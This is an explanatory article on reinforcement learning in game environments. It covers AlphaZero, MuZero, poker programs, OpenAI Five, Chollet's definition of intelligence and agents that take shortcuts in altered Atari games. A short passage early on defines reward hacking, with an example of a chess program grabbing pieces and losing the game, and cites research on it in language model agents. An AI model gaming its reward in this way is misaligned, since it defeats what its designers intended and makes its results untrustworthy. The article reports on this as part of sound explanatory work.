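# Closed-world rewards and narrow game-playing AI: the limits of reinforcement learning in open environments

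## Rewards, environments and what makes a world closed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher in future, without being shown the right answer. Programs trained this way became better than any human at backgammon, chess and Go, and researchers have since applied the method to robots, cars and the language models behind chatbots. The game-playing programs had an advantage that a car in traffic lacks, because a computer could run the whole game, including the scoring. Researchers disagree about how much of the success came from that advantage, and about whether it separates narrow skill from general intelligence.

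### The training loop

The *agent* is the program that chooses actions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on and receives observations from. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board, and the agent takes an *action*, such as a move. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy, which can be a table with one entry per position or a neural network with millions of adjustable weights.

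The standard formal model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. A chess position meets this requirement if it includes details such as castling rights. In poker, a player can't see the other players' cards, which affect what happens next. A *partially observable* version of the model covers such cases by having the agent choose based on everything it has observed so far.

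Training aims at the total reward over time, which the theory calls the *discounted return*:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, while the same reward ten steps away counts as 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. In a game that always ends, γ can be 1, in which case a win counts the same however long it takes. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps to its current policy.

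Values matter because rewards often come late. A chess program typically gets no reward until the end of the game, when it receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It still has to learn which of its forty earlier moves were good.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show how that happens. Suppose the agent plays crosses, receives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and keeps a table estimating its chance of winning from each position it leaves its opponent. Every unfinished position starts at 0.5. In position A, crosses hold the two top corners and a nought sits between them. The opponent carelessly takes the middle square on the left, and the agent takes the centre, which produces position B. Both diagonals now need only one more cross, so the opponent can block only one and the agent wins on the other.

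After each of its moves the agent shifts its estimate for the previous position part of the way towards its estimate for the new one:

V(previous) ← V(previous) + α[V(new) − V(previous)]

In this example, the step size α is 0.5 and a won position has the value 1. If the opponent makes the same mistake every time, the estimates change as follows.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
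| After one game | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After two games | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| After three games | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

In the first game, the win raises only the value of B, the position just before it. A's value stays the same because B's was still 0.5 when the agent reached B. In the second game, A's value moves towards B's new, higher value. The effect of the final score reaches one move further back with each game, until it reaches the opening. Against an opponent who sometimes took the centre, A's value would settle lower, near the true frequency of wins. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits it with superhuman play at backgammon. The agent has to try the centre at least once to find out that the move is good, so in some games it must try moves that look no better than the rest. In a larger game, it must do this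 a great many times.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the reward measures. *Reward hacking* is earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended, as when a chess program that gets points for captured pieces takes the pieces and loses the game. Çağatan (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, attributes it to misspecified objectives, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong optimisation.

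### Four conditions

Silver and Sutton write that agents trained in simulators never crossed from "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" to an open-ended reality. That phrase runs several properties together. An environment is a *closed world*, in the sense that matters for training, when it meets four conditions:

- its designers have fully specified the states and the moves available in each;
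- a program can compute what follows from each move, or the exact odds where chance enters;
- a program can compute the score;
- the agent can replay as often as its trainers like, at no cost beyond computing time and with no harm to anyone.

An environment that fails any of these is an *open environment*. A reward that a program computes exactly from the state, such as a win in chess, is a *rule-computed reward*. The "closed-world assumption" in logic is a different concept, a rule of inference that counts a statement as false if a database cannot establish it as true.

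| Environment | States and moves specified | Consequences computable | Score computable | Free replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes: win, draw or loss | Yes |
| Poker | Yes, though each player sees only part | Yes, with the odds of the deal | Yes: money won | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes, though fog hides much of the map | Yes, by running the game | Yes: win or loss | Yes, with heavy computing |
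| Code with tests | Yes, on a sealed test machine | Yes, by running the code | Yes for the tests, no for what the customer wanted | Yes on the test machine, no on a live system |
| Simulated house | Yes, within the simulator | Yes there, only roughly for a real house | Yes for "reach the kitchen", no for "make it homely" | Yes |
| City driving | No | Roughly | In part: arrival and collisions, but not good judgement | No |
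| Conversation | The words, but not the other person's mind | No | No | No |

In the games, the result of a move depends partly on the opponent's reply, which the rules do not determine. Trainers usually generate these replies with *self-play*, in which the agent plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself.

A closed world can be large, partly hidden and subject to chance. Poker and StarCraft II, a video game of armies and scouting, are as closed as chess. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov listed the properties that make Go easy to learn. Among other things, the game is deterministic, fully observable and easy to score, and it takes little computation to simulate. He thought only the huge number of possible moves made it hard. Dota 2, a team battle game, lacks several of these properties, since it runs continuously and hides part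 of the map from each side. OpenAI's agents still beat a human team at it, after thousands of years' worth of play on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. Kurenkov nevertheless considered Dota simple compared with the real world, because a program could simulate it and the agents played through a software interface, so they didn't need to see or to move a hand.

StarCraft's later history fits this account. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) said AI could not yet beat the game, and attributed this to the thousands of moves in a match and the speed at which players must make them. The article also reported that the poker program Libratus had finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after twenty days of play, without seeing their cards. In 2025 Silver and Sutton listed StarCraft and poker among the games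 where reinforcement learning had equalled or exceeded human performance. Hidden information made both games harder to learn, but programs still had a simulator to train in and a score to learn from.

A world can be simulated even when a reward for the task can't be computed. A simulator can track every cushion in a house and let an agent move them a million times, but it has no rule for deciding when a room is homely. Programming is closer to chess. Silver and Sutton point out that language models increasingly learn to program by running their code and observing what happens. But tests cover only what their writer thought of, so unlike the result of a chess game, where winning is the whole aim, a test score can be computed exactly and still not measure what the customer wants.

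Conversely, a task can have a computable reward but no simulator. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent giving fitness advice could take its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A program can calculate that reward exactly, but no program can calculate how a particular body will respond to the advice, and each trial takes weeks of a real person's time. Many other measurable quantities, such as profit and exam results, could also serve as rewards.

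Many tasks in ordinary software also lack an automatic score. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from their users' corrections, describes an agent in a digital workspace that gathers a lot of experience but has no automatic way to judge whether an action achieved what the user intended.

Engineers can close part of an open environment by building a simulator of it, but its usefulness depends on how faithful it is. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta that the celebrated game results all came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulated arm gets basic physics right but misses the fine detail of contact between surfaces, so a robot learning to screw on a bottle cap still has to practice on real bottles. A driving simulator may never produce a bird that flies straight at the camera. The agent can replay the simulated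 world freely, but that world differs somewhat from the street, and nobody has a complete list of the differences.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

"General" can describe a learning method or what the method produces, and accounts of game-playing AI often confuse the two. DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm, but each training run produced a network that played only one game.

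In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, based a formal definition of intelligence on this difference. He calls the learner an *intelligent system* and what it produces a *skill program*. An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. A task supplies situations and a scoring function. During training, the system generates skill programs, receives feedback on their responses and updates itself. Evaluation then uses one frozen skill program, without the system that made it.

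*Skill* is the average score of that frozen program over all possible evaluations. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to them, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

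The difficulty of generalising has a formula of its own:

GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. The "training solution" is the shortest skill program that performs perfectly in training, and the "solution" is the shortest one good enough to pass the evaluation. The ratio measures what fraction of the solution is missing from the training solution. It is zero if the training solution passes the evaluation unchanged, because the evaluation then requires nothing new. No algorithm can compute H for every input, so the formula can guide the design of tests but cannot be run as one.

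The definition gives a reason to distrust high scores on their own. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, without making the system any better at handling novelty. The paper gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations with good actions and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. More data never improves the table's ability to generalise, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. Closed worlds can supply unlimited data because they can be replayed freely, so skill in them is the weakest evidence of intelligence.

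The lookup table comparison is somewhat exaggerated. Chess and Go allow more possible games than the universe has atoms, and as Quanta Magazine notes, no machine could meet every situation in them and record it in a table, so a strong player has to cope with positions it has never seen. On Chollet's scale, this is *local* generalisation, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind within a known task. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee, and Chollet's example is a car that can drive itself anywhere. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. On this scale, a *narrow* system is skilled at fixed tasks, while a *general* one can acquire new skills across many tasks from little experience.

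Chollet offers the definition as one useful definition among several. It came with a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made up of grid puzzles meant to require little beyond the basic knowledge that all people share. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach may tie general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures skill at those puzzles. The objection applies more to the benchmark than to the definition, which works with any set of tasks an evaluator chooses. Chollet calls the value of one set over another "entirely subjective", so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system is general.

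## How a score computed by rule trains a game player

Programs that learn from their own games are nearly as old as programs that play games. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved partly by playing one side, alpha, against another, beta. Temporal-difference learning, the method in the noughts-and-crosses example, first appeared in a program of this kind. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the method to train TD-Gammon, which played backgammon against itself until it matched human experts. Quanta Magazine describes its strategies as unorthodox but effective. TD-Gammon still relied on people to identify the important features of a position.

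These methods worked less well in Go. According to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade off. Then AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo's first network to predict people's moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it through self-play. A year later Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi.

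AlphaZero is a clear example of learning from a computed score, because its designers gave it little besides the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything they supplied. The program used the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board, built in how the pieces move, scaled the program's random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and cut off very long games. They gave it no openings or piece values.

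### Two outputs and a search

AlphaZero's network takes a position s, encoded as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one per move, and works as a quick policy. In Go it has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. In chess it has 4,672, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The second output, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. In a game without draws, a value of 0.5 corresponds to winning three times out of four.

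Both outputs are rough guesses, so the program checks them by looking ahead. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one branch at a time. Each "simulation" follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. Earlier Go programs then played a fast, random game from that position to see who won. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains that the newer program skips these games and relies on the network's evaluation.

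For every move a from a position s, the tree stores four numbers:

- P(s, a), the probability the network gave the move;
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have gone through it;
- W(s, a), the sum of the values those simulations returned;
- Q(s, a), their average, which is W divided by N.

At each position on the way down, AlphaGo Zero follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

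U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum under the root counts all simulations run from that position so far, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. Q is high for moves that have turned out well. U is high for moves that the network rated as likely but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks with each visit to the move.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations through them, so the square root of the simulation count is 4.

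| Move | P | N | W | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The 17th simulation goes through B, although the network rated A twice as likely. From there the program applies the same formula at each position until it reaches a new one. It sets up that position from the rules, and the network evaluates it at, say, 0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The program then adds this value to W for every move along the path, flipping its sign at alternate levels because v describes the prospects of whoever moves next. B now has N = 5, W = 1.4 and Q = 0.28. On the next simulation its total is about 0.49 against 0.31 for A, so the search goes through B again. If the network had evaluated the new position at −0.6, B's average would have dropped to 0.04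 and its total to about 0.25, and the next simulation would have gone through A.

If a walk reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual result in place of the network's estimate.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. Suppose they are divided 200, 560 and 40 among the three moves. Dividing by 800 gives the *search probabilities*, written π, of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's initial probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the search has reversed the ranking of A and B. In a match, the program plays the most-visited move. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to π. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each training search, so that it tries moves to which the network gave low probabilities.

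### From a finished game to a changed network

In a training game, AlphaZero plays both sides this way with the same network. When the game ends, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches that result to every position in the game, reversing the sign where the other side was to move. Each position s, with its search probabilities π and its result z, becomes a training example.

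Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs were from these targets:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the player lost, it is 1.44. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. It multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds the products and changes the sign. In the example, this term is about 1.09 with natural logarithms. It would fall to 0.75, its lowest possible value for this π, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The last term penalises large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games. Its constant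 c is unrelated to the one in the search.

The search probabilities train the network to predict immediately what previously took hundreds of simulations to find. Better predictions make the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets. On its own, this loop could reinforce errors shared by the network and the search. The other target, the result z, prevents that because it is computed from the rules of the game.

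At the start the weights are random, so v and p are meaningless and the program plays aimlessly, but each game still ends with a winner. The network first learns to evaluate positions near the end, where a search of a few moves reaches finished games that the program can score exactly. Once the network evaluates those positions well, searches that begin a little earlier can use its estimates. Knowledge of the result spreads backwards through the game, as it did in noughts and crosses.

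AlphaGo Zero also tested new networks before using them to generate training games. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 per cent. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

### Results and costs

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published AlphaZero's final results in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They replaced the preprint's matches, played at a minute a move, with games played at three hours plus 15 seconds a move. The table lists the final results beside AlphaGo Zero's.

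| Program | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% |
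| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

The chess training took only nine hours because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised neural-network chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to produce the games. In those nine hours the program played 44 million games against itself, more than a thousand every second. A person playing ten games a day would take some 12,000 years to play that many. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. In its longer run it played 29 million games.

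In a chess match, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time because its network had learned which moves were worth searching. But search, which runs the game's rules forward during play, still provided a large part of the playing strength. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is slightly below that of the first published AlphaGo, which beat a European champion but was much weaker than later versions.

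Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on human games, to compare it with the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves correctly 54 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero mastered "ladders", chases that can run diagonally across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners meet them early.

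### What a computed score supplies

The most obvious benefit is that the program always records the winner correctly, and nobody has to judge whether a position was good. An individual label can still mislead, because a player may lose from a winning position, which the program then labels −1. Over many games such accidents average out, leaving the true frequency of wins from positions of that kind. If a biased judge had supplied the labels, averaging would not have removed the bias.

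The program can also make as many labels as it needs. Silver and colleagues first trained the original AlphaGo's evaluation network on complete human games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, which was much easier than collecting 30 million human games. With these positions, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions, so the network was memorising very little.

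Self-play adds an opponent that is always as strong as the learner. A fully predictable result provides no information. In information theory, a game between equals with no draws yields one bit, while a game that one side wins 99 times in 100 yields about 0.08 of a bit. A beginner who only ever played a world champion would lose almost every game, and the results would do little to distinguish better moves from worse ones. Against a copy of itself, the learner wins about half its games at every stage, and small improvements change the results. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the opponent in self-play immediately uses any new discovery against the player who made it.

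Finally, reward hacking requires a difference between what the program measures and what its designers want, and in chess there is none because both are winning the game. Even Go required a small adjustment, though. Human players under Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules settle the boundaries of their territories before counting, and Silver and colleagues point out that these rules give no well-defined score if a game stops earlier. For training they used Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any position, and they returned to Chinese rules for the matches. The two sets of rules agree closely enough that the switch did not visibly hurt the program's play.

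### Stones, territory and the final result

In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, the reward is zero at every step before the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero works the same way, and AlphaZero adds a 0 for draws. These programs are often described instead as collecting points as they play. For example, Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, write that a Go program scores after each action and "obtains one point for each of the opponent's stones it captures", along with a point for each intersection of territory. They cite the 2016 AlphaGo paper.

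Territory decides who wins a game of Go, but the program counts it only once, at the end, to determine who has more. A win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty. The network also produces a number for every position, which can be mistaken for a running score. It predicts the final result and does not add to the program's reward.

Rewarding captures would probably have produced a worse player. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, like a human beginner. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once, and one of these games ended in a half-point win. AlphaZero learned to give up pieces in chess for a long-term advantage. Points for material would have discouraged both developments, and the designers would have had to decide how many points a sacrifice was worth.

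The error also affects the argument that Landgrebe and Smith build on it. They hold that reinforcement learning works only where a machine can score every move automatically, and that conversation allows no such scoring. AlphaGo needed only one automatic score for the whole game. Their requirement would wrongly exclude tasks such as finding a formal proof, where a machine can check the end result but there is no sensible way to score the steps. They also say that a conversation has no win that anyone could score consistently. That objection does not depend on the error and still needs an answer.

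### Relaxing the conditions

Chess shares the properties that Kurenkov listed for Go, such as a fully visible board. Both games are also short, and the program knows their rules. Later systems gave up some of these conveniences, making it possible to see which ones the method needed.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's approach as most directly suited to games of perfect information, where both players see the whole state. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, which makes a bet harder to value. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance at $200, so calling breaks even if one such bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should fold if the player bluffs less often than that and call if the player bluffs more often. The value of betting a strong hand therefore depends on how often the player would have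 made the same bet with a weak one. A search that starts from the actual cards and gives each position a single value cannot work out that value.

Poker programs therefore have to find a strategy for all the hands a player might hold. The poker program DeepStack trained an evaluation function on self-play and used it in *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a procedure that goes through the game repeatedly and, at each decision, shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. Libratus could not see the full state of the game, but its world was otherwise closed. Its score was money, which is what poker players are trying to win, so the score still matched the aim.

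MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans without being given the rules of the game. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero's search instead uses a *world model*, a learned predictor of what the environment will do next. The model has three parts. A representation function turns the observations so far into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes that state and an imagined action, and returns the next internal state and the expected reward. A prediction function produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on internal states.

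In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs its model forward five moves and compares the predictions with what followed: the rewards received, the search probabilities at each move and, in board games, the final result. The model's states only have to preserve what helps predict these three things, so they don't have to look like a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, where earlier programs that planned with a learned model had lagged behind programs that learned without one. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go player ten seconds a move, a hundred times as long as in training, its learned model worked as well as a perfect one. On Atari, though, longer searches helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations,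 which they tentatively attributed to errors in the model.

These results qualify a warning that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave Quanta Magazine in 2018. He saw a huge difference between a perfect model of an environment and a learned estimate, especially where reality is complex. That difference disappeared in board games. But although MuZero was not given the rules, its trainers still needed them, because a computer used the rules to run the games MuZero learned from and to supply the results.

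MuZero used 20 billion frames of play to reach its best Atari scores, which is around ten years of non-stop play at the console's 60 frames a second. The researchers also tested a version that went back over old games with its improved network to learn more from each. With 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, its median score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 per cent for the full version. Even this version needed more practice than most people would give to one game. The published method assumed that an action always has the same effect, and it did not directly address poker.

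Real-time strategy games are harder in another way, because they are long and fast as well as partly hidden. Plaat counts DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, among the breakthroughs of self-play. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then trained against a changing population of its own versions. Its trainers could still run the game at will, and each game still ended with a clear winner.

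*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's fuller account of OpenAI Five, its team of agents for Dota 2. By the paper's calculation, a 45-minute match involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each decision, the agent receives some 16,000 values describing what its team can see and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A win at the end therefore provides little training signal for early decisions. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 20,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its face value.

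The designers therefore did what Landgrebe and Smith thought the Go programmers had done, and added rewards during play for events such as gathering resources. They also counted characters' deaths and subtracted whatever the opposing team earned. They chose these signals at the start from their own knowledge of Dota and found them important for successful training. A program still computed every reward exactly from the state of the game, but the total no longer matched the aim exactly, because it included the designers' opinion of what tends to win matches. That opinion proved good enough, and they could still test it by whether the system beat other teams.

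OpenAI Five's designers also simplified the game. Dota 2 players normally pick from 117 characters, or "heroes", but OpenAI Five could handle only 17. The designers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once, and they used ordinary scripts to choose what to buy. The agents received the state of the game as lists of numbers, because drawing every frame would have taken many times more computing power.

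Training took 180 days, spread over ten months. The agents played their latest version in 80 per cent of practice games and older versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues report that the system learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds. If sustained for 180 days, that comes to tens of thousands of years of Dota. The rules also changed during training, because the game's publisher kept releasing new versions, including one that the team adopted eight days before its biggest match. To avoid starting again each time, the engineers developed a method they called "surgery", which transfers a trained network's skill to an altered network or game. They used it more than twenty times.

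In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, in two straight games. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 wins in games that the human side abandoned, but without them the rate is still 99 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. OpenAI Five played all these matches in the restricted game, and nobody showed that the same agents could play with all 117 heroes.

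| System | What its makers gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Sight of the whole state | Known rules and odds, exact score, free replay |
| MuZero | The program's knowledge of the rules | A computer that ran the true game, exact score, free replay |
| AlphaStar | Full sight, short games, a random start | The running game, win or loss, free replay |
| OpenAI Five | Full sight, short games, a reward identical with the aim | The running game, computed rewards, free replay |

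Full information, short games and a program that knows the rules were therefore helpful but not necessary. Every project, however, had a computed score and an environment that the trainers could rerun at will. None tried to do without either, so this does not prove that superhuman play requires them. When the designers gave up one of the other features, they could make up for it with more practice, up to the tens of thousands of years behind OpenAI Five. That much practice was possible only because a lost game used up nothing but electricity and computing time.

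## Why the trained player stays narrow

Practice on this scale made each program very strong at one game. But a score measures only what an agent does in the situations that come up in training, and policies that behave identically in those situations may behave very differently in new ones.

### Policies that earn the same return

A game played by an agent is a sequence of states and actions. The probability that a policy π produces a particular sequence τ depends on the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

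P(τ | π) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The policy's expected return is the average return over all sequences, weighted by these probabilities:

J(π) = Σ_τ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

Two policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in every state reached during training will produce the same games equally often and earn the same expected return. Yet one may respond to what matters in the game, while the other relies on a coincidence that holds in every training game. No score computed from their play in training can reveal this difference, however exact it is, and neither can further practice in the same situations.

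The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which policy a training run produces. The network's structure, the form of its input and its random starting weights can all affect the result, and they often favour whatever regularity is easiest to learn. In *shortcut learning*, a system learns to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but has no necessary connection with it.

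One example is the Atari game Pong, a simple form of table tennis. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and researchers record the agent's points minus its opponent's. The opponent follows a short script that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle is therefore usually at about the same height as the ball, so an agent can play well by watching either one.

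*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. This is hard to detect by inspecting an agent, because maps of the parts of the screen that most affect its choices highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if it tracked the ball directly.

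The researchers instead changed the game so that the coincidence no longer held. They kept the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, and left the ball, the agent's paddle and the scoring unchanged. The new opponent should be no harder to beat, but the score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 18 points to −15. A player that moves at random scores about −20.6.

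Another agent, trained with the same algorithm on the same game, received images that showed only the objects, without the background. It also scored 18 in ordinary Pong, but it still won by 12 points when the opponent's paddle stopped moving. Both agents had earned the same score in training, so only the altered game showed that they had learned different things.

The ordinary score would have discouraged the shortcut if training had included some games with the altered opponent. The agent that uses the shortcut scores 18 against the ordinary opponent and −15 against the altered one. A hypothetical agent that tracks the ball might score 18 against both. If a fraction q of the training games used the altered opponent, the ball-tracking agent would average 33q points more per game. This advantage is zero when no games use the altered opponent, but with one altered game in ten it is 3.3 points,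 and training would favour the agent that tracks the ball.

### Atari games made easier

The altered Pong belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made them by editing the console's memory while the games ran. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so when an agent failed, it was unclear whether it had learned the wrong thing or faced a harder task. Most of HackAtari's changes should make a game easier or make no difference to a person.

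The main experiment tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Six kinds of agent, named after their training algorithms, took screen images as input: DQN, M-DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. Several object-based agents instead received information about the objects on the screen. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. None had practised the variations, and none could learn during the test.

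To check that the variations were easy, the researchers recruited 160 people online, without seeking out professional gamers, and analysed the results of 128, aged 18 to 73. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by a variation, for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

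The table gives some of the average scores, before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
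| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All the agents did worse on the variations as a whole. To compare games with different scoring scales, Blüml and colleagues subtracted a random player's score and calculated the percentage change in what remained. In Pong, the PPO agent's margin over a random player fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, or by 85 per cent, while the human margin rose from 5.4 to 8.4, or by 55 per cent.

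These percentages measure how well each player's existing skill carried over, not who played better. PPO was far ahead of the human beginners in ordinary Pong, and even after its score collapsed, it was only three points behind them. In Space Invaders, both agents in the table still scored several times as much as people after the change.

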